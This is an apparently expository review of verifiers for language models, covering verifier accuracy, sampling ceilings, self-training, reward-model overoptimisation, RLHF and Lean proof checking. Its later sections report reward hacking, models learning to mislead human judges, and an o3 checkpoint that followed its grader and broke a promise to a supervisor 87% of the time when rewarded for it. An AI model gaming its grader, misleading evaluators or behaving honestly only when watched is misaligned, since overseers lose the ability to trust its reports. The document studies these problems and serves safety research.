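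To train such a verifier, the team had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks of solutions while looking at a reference solution, and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. Training made the verifier more likely to write checks like these, followed by the right "Yes" or "No". At test time, its score for a solution was the average probability of "Yes" over 32 separate checks. A 7B verifier trained this way raised accuracy on school mathematics to 91.7%, compared with 87.8% when the training checks were written without the reference.

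A 9B verifier of this kind, choosing among 16 solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, raised accuracy on school problems from 73% to 93.4%. Most of that rise didn't depend on the verifier's reasoning, since verifiers that output only a number also helped a great deal. Reasoning helped more clearly on harder competition problems that the verifiers had not trained on, where a number-only verifier needed 6.4 times as many solutions to do as well. Training one model to both solve and check problems improved both skills, although too many solutions in the training data made it a worse verifier.

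### Training the verifier and the generator together

Checking final answers doesn't help when the task is to prove something. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers had nearly mastered contests that ask for numbers, but often wrote invalid proofs and then judged them valid. To fix this, the team trained a verifier and a generator in turn.

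Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors and 0 to those with fundamental flaws. The verifier had to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, so predicting 0.5 for a proof they had scored 0 earned a reward of 0.5.

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, since the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from the same meta-verifier.

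The generator had to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A generator that wrote a worthless proof earned nothing if it called the proof perfect, but 0.24 if it identified the flaws correctly and gave itself 0. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier falls behind. Shao and colleagues tried to preserve the gap by producing new training labels automatically. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every flaw it reports. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses giving that score hold up. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This process replaced human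 labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. However, if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when given a large amount of computation. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

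Human grading is the expensive part of this method, and several 2026 systems reduce it. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), combining agreement among several models with human audits cut the labelling work more than 12-fold. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, need only problems with reference solutions and no human grades. They show one copy of a model the reference solution and train another copy, which doesn't see it, to produce the same critiques. Finding a flaw is easier with a correct solution to compare against, so the first copy can teach the second.

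The test used problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time. The generator revised its answers over 20 rounds in response to critiques and reached 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with a trained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, reached 17.8% without a verifier. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters did almost as well as the 8B one, at 26.4%, and one with 1.7 billion reached 21.7%. Training can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of using a smaller verifier.

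Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator while it received the verifier's critiques. On the same hard problems, its first-attempt success rate with no verifier present rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, after further ordinary training had stopped helping. Much of this came from practice at revising. A generator that learned from its own critiques, and never saw a reference solution, did nearly as well on first attempts across all the test problems (29.8% against 31.2%). The trained verifier made more difference when it stayed available for 20 rounds (43.3% against 39.4%). Learning to check can also help in programming. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained to judge solutions before it was trained to write them reached an accuracy of about 0.38, compared with 0.33 for one trained only to write them.

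Even so, the best verifiers accept too many bad proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a verdict earned full credit only if its reasons and the location of the error also matched the experts' judgment. By that standard, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model tested, rejected just 55.8% of invalid proofs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95% of valid proofs but rejected only 32% of invalid ones. When only the verdict counted, rejection rates were 12.3 points higher on average, so models often reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. Model graders can also overrate a system as a whole. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a model grading DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on a hard benchmark gave an average score of 73.8, 11.9 points above the human rating.

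Moshkov, Ge and colleagues ran into this problem at the 2026 Olympiad (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). They trained one model by imitation on 414,890 examples, more than half of them proof checks. They trained another with a reward like DeepSeekMath-V2's but without the self-assessment part. Each model judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts gave it full marks.

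The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32, as did a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on the two problems that earned one point.

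## How much can a model gain from an imperfect verifier?

A language model that fails a problem on its first attempt often solves it on a later one, but repeated sampling helps only if a verifier can find the correct answer. Researchers therefore distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of N answers is right, from selection, choosing a right answer when there is one.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers to each problem. On a sample of 128 problems from the MATH test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 draws and 98.4% with 10,000. The team then picked one answer per problem, either by taking the most common one or by using a model trained to score answers. The method that improved most picked a correct answer for 40.5% of the problems with 100 draws and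 41.4% with 10,000. Taking the most common answer can't help when the right one turns up only a few times in 10,000 draws.

Some of that coverage is probably luck. Coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one answer to 57% with 10,000, and the grading compared only final answers, which are often small whole numbers that are easy to guess. A verifier that reads the reasoning would find nothing sound behind a lucky guess. On easier school problems, though, the team read 105 solutions that reached the right number and found valid reasoning in over 90%, so a better verifier would usually have had valid reasoning to recognise.

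By July 2026, coverage on some hard tasks was close to complete. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled attempts from the whole public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of long command-line tasks. An oracle, a verifier that never makes a mistake, would have solved 98.9% of the tasks by choosing among these attempts.

Kwok and colleagues tested their own verifier on smaller pools. It compared attempts two at a time and scored each from 1 to 20, averaging over all the scores the judging model could have given instead of taking the most likely one. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, had earlier tried a different method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests to fix software. They kept the three proposed fixes that passed the most model-written tests, then had a model write more tests to tell those three apart.

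| Attempts to choose from | Random pick | Verifier's pick | Oracle's pick | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, ten by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

With real verifiers, models gained between a quarter and a half of what they would have gained with an oracle. The rows differ in too many ways to show a trend.

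### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

Recall that if a generator is right with probability p, and a verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then by Bayes' rule an accepted answer is right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. The generator has the same p on every attempt at a given problem, so the first answer to pass is no more likely to be right if it comes on the hundredth attempt than if it comes on the first.

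Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model answers correctly with probability p. If p is 0.1, 1,000 answers include 100 right ones, of which 90 pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 90 also pass, so half of the accepted answers are right. If p is 0.01, 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones pass out of 1,000, so about 8% of the accepted answers are right.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a right answer after N samples, when the system picks at random among the accepted ones. It is the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. In the second example s is 0.108, which gives these results:

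| Samples | Coverage | Success with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 8.3% |

Verifier errors do the most harm on hard problems, because the verifier can only multiply the odds that an answer is right by t/f, here 9. Odds of 1 to 9 become even, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 11. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right at p = 0.01, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one wrong answer in a thousand. False rejections matter less. A verifier that rejects half of all right answers but never accepts a wrong one has a ceiling of 100% and needs only about twice as many samples.

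An average success rate doesn't show how many problems are hard for the model. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct on 96% of them. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Uneven difficulty also lowers the ceiling. With the verifier above, the ceiling would be 77% if p were 0.27 on every problem. If p were instead 0.53 on half of them and 0.01 on the rest, with the same average, the ceiling would be 91% on the first half and 8% on the second, or about 50% overall.

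Lu and colleagues checked how well the ceiling predicts real gains. They had 12 models verify one another's answers, for 144 pairings, and let each generator try up to ten answers until the verifier accepted one. The predicted gain tracked the measured gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

A verifier can lower a model's score when the model gets very few attempts. Iyengar studied a software agent that fixed 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt each. Discarding every fix that a judging model rated below 0.5 cut that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

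### Checking again

Checking each answer several times can raise the ceiling. Suppose the verifier above checks each answer three times, its errors are independent, and an answer must pass every time. Then 73% of right answers pass but only 0.1% of wrong ones, and the ceiling at p = 0.01 rises from 8% to 88%.

The gain from repeated checks depends almost entirely on the verifier's errors being independent. If the verifier accepts the same 2% of wrong answers on every check, more checks cannot bring f below 2%. The ceiling at p = 0.01 then stays below 34%, even if the verifier accepts every right answer.

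Iyengar's data show both outcomes. They include verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and to the GPQA science questions. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On MATH-500, nine calls accepted slightly more right answers (95.5% against 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% against 50.7%), and success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most judges make. On GPQA, where most judges did not share the same mistakes, nine calls accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 answers to choose from and by 4.8 points with 64.

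Kwok and colleagues found a similar limit with a single judging model. Repeating each comparison 16 times raised the share in which it preferred the successful attempt from 74.7% to 77.5%, and most of the gain came from the first few repeats. Asking three narrower questions instead (whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors) gave 78.3%, while each question alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%.

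Asking a verifier to judge an answer in different ways may therefore help more than repeating the same question. Song and colleagues had the same model judge each answer in several ways, such as giving a score out of ten or labelling it "Correct" or "Incorrect". For a 7B Qwen-1.5 model, the verdicts from different methods correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.39). Keeping only answers that passed under every method improved the selection gain in nearly all cases.

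### Tests that miss bugs

In programming, the verifier is often a set of tests, and these are rarely complete. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests decided which programs were correct. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed a faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers.

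Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so even unlimited sampling could not have closed the gap.

Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite, that the tests pass a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. On HumanEval that share, f, ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A stronger model can have a higher f and still have fewer wrong programs among those that pass, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model were right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, f values of 1.5% and 31% would make 88% of the weak model's passing programs correct and 97% of the strong one's.

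Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a system should stop retrying. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a rate of 13%. The tests passed all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, so retrying can raise the success rate to at most 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Each failed attempt also makes it more likely that the task is hard. After two failures, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 3%, and the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after two attempts, even if computation is free.

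In the experiments, when a bug cost four times what a correct program was worth, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted. In the theoretical model, at a cost ratio of ten, the best choice for almost every language model was to make no attempts. The best limit depends a good deal on the language model. For the Code Llama and Command families, errors built up slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the cost of a bug was low.

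### Checkers that reject right answers

For mathematics, developers often use a short program that compares the model's final answer with a reference. It needs no judgment, but it has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Xin (2026) audited four widely used checkers of this kind in *Where the Verifier Fails*. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake.

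The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these equivalent answers. The strictest checker rejected half of those that differed only in spacing or punctuation. It was one of two configurations of the same software library, and the two disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration, although earlier reports had attributed such failures to the difficulty of reading mathematical notation.

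Another checker never rejected an equivalent answer it could read, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of equivalent answers. It also allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted off-by-one mistakes whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000 but rejected 9,001 when the answer was 9,000.

Xin built the variants instead of collecting them from models, so these rates don't show how often the checkers fail in practice. But the failures are systematic, which makes them worse than the formula suggests. A false rejection requires one extra sample if the next answer has an independent chance of passing. But if a model ends every answer with a full stop and the checker rejects answers that end that way, drawing more samples won't help.

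### Training on what passes

A verifier can also improve the generator. The model writes many answers, the verifier filters them, developers train the model on those that pass, and the cycle repeats. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used such a loop in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). They had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers and trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer. When the model failed a question, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there.

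STaR checks a model's answers against an answer key. Song and colleagues studied the version in which the model judges its own answers, and showed why the gap limits how much the model can improve. If the model's accuracy is J, the answers that survive filtering have accuracy J + gap. If training teaches the model to imitate those answers to within an error of ε, its accuracy rises by the gap, plus or minus ε.

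The extra ε can make the method look better than it is. After one round, Qwen-1.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from. They were no better at mathematics than their training data, but they had learned to put their answers where the grading program checked for them.

As with repeated checking, how far the loop can go depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are independent. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If its mistakes were independent in each round, the odds of a right answer would double every time, and accuracy would go from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%. If instead the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round of perfect training the model produces only answers that the verifier accepts, a third of them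 wrong. The verifier accepts everything in the second round, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 67%.

Real models behaved more like the second case. Song and colleagues ran the loop on school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for all sizes. When they used a cruder check, the probability that the 7B model assigned to the word "Correct", the gap vanished after one round.

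The answers also became less varied. After training, the 7B model was more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within a hundred or so. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to identify its rare right answers, so training removes them. Self-training therefore improves the typical answer but reduces coverage, which is a bad tradeoff for anyone who later gets a better verifier.

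Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-improvement as sharpening, or shifting a model's probabilities towards the answers it is most certain of. A model may have "hidden knowledge", in that its certainty tracks quality, but finding its most certain answers takes a great deal of computation because there are so many possible answers. Sampling many answers and keeping the best requires this computation for every question, whereas self-training does it in advance so that the model gives such answers straight away.

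This account explains both the gain and its limit. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over a dozen mistakes. If it is most certain of its most common answer, sharpening moves it towards the right one. If one mistake instead has a probability of 45%, sharpening moves the model towards that mistake. In both cases, sharpening only shifts probability among answers the model could already give.

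### Improving the verifier as well

For the loop to continue, the verifier also has to improve, and it needs something to learn from. The training methods in the previous section bring in information that the generator lacks, such as Wu and Raghunathan's reference solutions or the mathematicians' scores used in DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeekMath-V2 later replaced those scores with automatic labels, a step that resembled sharpening applied to the verifier. The verifier got no new information, but it learned to reach in one reading a verdict that used to take many.

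A verifier from a different model family is another source of information. Lu and colleagues found that generators generally gained the most from such verifiers, but they tested fixed models and did not train a generator and verifier together.

A verifier can help without fully keeping pace with the generator. Suppose a generator improves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9, and its mistakes become so subtle that the verifier's false acceptance rate triples from 10% to 30%, while it continues to accept 90% of right answers. The share of accepted answers that are right still rises from 90% to 96%. But filtering now raises accuracy by only 6 percentage points, down from 40, so each further round of training on accepted answers can improve the generator less.

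A verifier can also help when its scores are only part of the reward. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with an answer key and added their verifier's scores to the reward. Early in training, the model's answers to a problem are often all wrong. The answer key alone then gives the model nothing to learn from, but the verifier can still rank the reasoning. The model reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer steps than with the answer key alone.

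Resetting a verifier's pass mark can correct some of its apparent decline against a stronger generator, without retraining. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, gave to wrong MATH-500 answers by Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did, which is about what chance would give. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so when a better generator's wrong code starts passing them, somebody has to write more tests.

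## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its judge?

Researchers usually test a verifier on ordinary answers, which nobody has selected for high scores. Developers then use the verifier to pick the highest-scoring answer or to train the generator to produce high-scoring answers. Both uses favour whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the verifier overrates.

Suppose that half of a model's answers to a question are right. The verifier gives every right answer 8 out of 10 and nearly every wrong one 3, but 1% of wrong answers look perfect and score 10. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the verifier scores the right one higher 99% of the time. But when it picks the highest-scoring answer from a large number of samples, it will almost always pick a wrong one, because the samples will almost certainly include a wrong answer that scores 10.

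| Samples | Chance of at least one perfect-looking wrong answer | Chance that the picked answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% |
| 100 | 39% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.7% |

When a verifier only passes or fails answers, drawing more samples eventually stops improving the results. Ranking the answers can give worse results, because with enough samples the top-ranked answer is almost always a wrong one that the verifier scored too highly.

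A wrong answer that looks perfect gets a higher reward than a right one, so training makes such answers more common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a verifier's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise raises the scores of different answers at different times, but a bias towards long answers raises their scores every time, so the model learns to write longer answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises in this way while true quality stalls or falls.

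### Over-optimising a learned verifier

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a fixed model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" verifier instead. They trained smaller verifiers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold verifier would choose. They then optimised a generator against each small verifier, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold verifier.

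The small verifier's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The constant α sets how quickly true quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the verifier's mistakes reduce it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and would return to its starting level at d = 5. The team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

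Larger verifiers had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. Verifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Generator size mattered less, and generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance.

Random noise in the verifier cannot explain the fall. If noise varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average, but picking higher scores still improves quality. Quality falls only if the verifier's mistakes are concentrated among unusual answers. For example, if longer answers tended to be better in the verifier's training data, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping.

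These experiments used GPT-3 models and a gold verifier that was itself a model, so they did not measure any difference between that verifier's preferences and what people want. Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a generator directly on people's preferences, with no separate verifier.

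Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold verifier to find out how much additional training data helps. They found that the highest true gain grows in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the small verifier. This growth is so slow that doubling √(log M) from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. In their mathematical model, no way of using the comparisons can beat this rate. The experiments fit it well, although for the smallest verifier a formula with log M fits almost equally well.

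In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer against a rubric during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If GPT-4o-mini had been more generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

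### When the judges are people

Developers often train models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgments, train a verifier to imitate them, and use its scores as rewards for the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

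The study used 250 reading questions and 250 programming problems. For reading, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, recruited through a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

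The team trained the reading model against either a verifier based on judgments of similar arguments or one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
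| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The team calculated the acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so any difference between the rates did not come from the model failing on different questions. The evaluators also put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained models' answers.

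But the reading results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage to under 500 tokens. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The verifier never received the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

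They reran the general-preferences version with the full passage, a newer model and a prompt that asked it to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lack of progress, but not all of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, although the code for the programming version also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

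In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team answered that training code often shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Many real judges are in that position. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when a verifier can't see the information it needs, but weak evidence that training on human approval usually misleads people.

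### Models that track what the grader rewards

In these experiments, a model can drift towards the verifier's mistakes without any information about the verifier. Gao and colleagues noted that a more capable model might manipulate its verifier, but thought their own models too weak to do so. Such manipulation would require the model's behaviour to depend on what it believes its grader, the automatic verifier that scores it during training, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

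Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four checkpoints saved at different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a model may recognise a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. The difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

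Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more, though the increase was clear on some tests and mixed on others. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

The team then used documents about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. When the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, the latest checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. The earliest checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

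To check the method, the team trained models to please one known party, and the method usually identified that party. The results describe checkpoints without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released, but they still matter for measuring verifiers. A model like this could behave honestly whenever it expects a check for honesty, so a good score would not show how it behaves when it doesn't expect one.

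### Ordinary and optimised answers

A generator–verifier gap measured on ordinary answers is therefore likely to overstate the gap that remains once someone optimises against the verifier. Suppose a generator is right half the time and people accept 80% of its right answers. If they also accept 41% of its wrong ones, as in the first row of Wen's results, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50% to 66%. If the same people accept 65% of wrong answers to the same questions, accuracy rises to only 55%.

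The size of the overstatement depends on how hard someone optimises and on the kind of verifier. In the toy case, picking the best of ten answers was safe, but picking the best of a thousand was disastrous. Optimisation can't weaken Freivalds' test, because the test's guarantee covers every wrong matrix product.

### Can the verifier keep pace?

One response is to use a stronger verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, and judged both against an independent panel of three leading models. On medical answers from the untrained generator, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of rubric criteria, and gpt-oss-120b on 92%.

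Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the verifier that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, and generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern to the main 7-billion-parameter one. With the strong verifier, the share was much lower, staying between 15% and 21%.

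The strong verifier did not fix the rubric, though. After training with it, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. The trained model's answers became longer and more complete, but also less accurate and less relevant. Even a verifier that applied the rubrics perfectly would have rewarded these answers, because the fault was in the rubrics.

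Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the verifier regularly also helps. If developers train a new verifier on fresh judgments at k points during reinforcement learning, the final gold score rises by βd log k, so going from one verifier to two adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same each time, and the new verifiers don't reduce the part of the error that comes from random noise.

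A variation that takes fewer resources is to change what the verifier rewards. Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single criterion was always rewarded. On science questions, the gold score still fell from its peak, by 18.0 points with 30% dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped, compared with 21.5 with none dropped. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing weak rubrics before training begins. Neither method makes the verifier more accurate.

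The most ambitious response is to train the verifier or a critic alongside the generator, so that it learns from the generator's latest mistakes. DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence that this can work, but its verifier, like Wu and Raghunathan's, needed outside information to train on. Without an expert or a known solution to show what the verifier missed, the generator may get better at making the mistakes that neither model detects.

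## Is checking a mathematical proof easier than finding it?

A person, or now a language model, can check a proof by reading it and judging whether each step follows from the ones before. Alternatively, someone can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Length and confident prose don't affect the program's result, so the reward hacking that fools trained judges doesn't work on it.

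Ordinary proofs are slow to read because they leave out most of the argument. To show that two even numbers have an even sum, a textbook might write them as 2a and 2b and note that the sum is 2(a + b). Lean also needs the rule that allows the rearrangement and the fact that a + b is a whole number. In a research paper, "by a standard argument" can stand for several pages, which the reader must reconstruct or trust. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) estimates in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Confirming a specific error that someone else has found takes a few minutes.

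### What a Lean check guarantees

Only a small part of Lean, called the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid, and Lean's developers keep it small so that people can audit it. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, so a machine-checked proof from an unsupervised model can be believable.

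The condition about assumptions matters in practice. Lean has a placeholder that tells it to accept a result without proof, so people can work on a long proof out of order. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit of 44 model-written proofs that had compiled, meaning Lean had processed them without an error. The auditors rejected 19 for relying on the placeholder. The placeholder is easy to detect because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses.

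The checker can also be wrong. The official notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug, fixed on 28 July, that a malicious program could use to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug but had an unrelated one, and a single file could exploit both. The British mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had recommended a second checker decades earlier, in a passage that *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes. He wanted someone else to redo the problem with a different program on a different machine, and thought it right to describe such work as one would an experiment.

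Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the formal statement says what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. But 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that formal statement is false.

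Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false. Anyone trying to prove it would soon notice the mistake, because a false statement can't be proved. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone asked a model to disprove the theorem and made the same mistake, the model could give three zeros as a counterexample, and Lean would accept the proof.

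Checking the statement can take a minute or many days, depending on how many of its terms are already defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions experts have checked.

| Formal statement | Code a person must read to know what it means | Length of the written proof |
|---|---|---|
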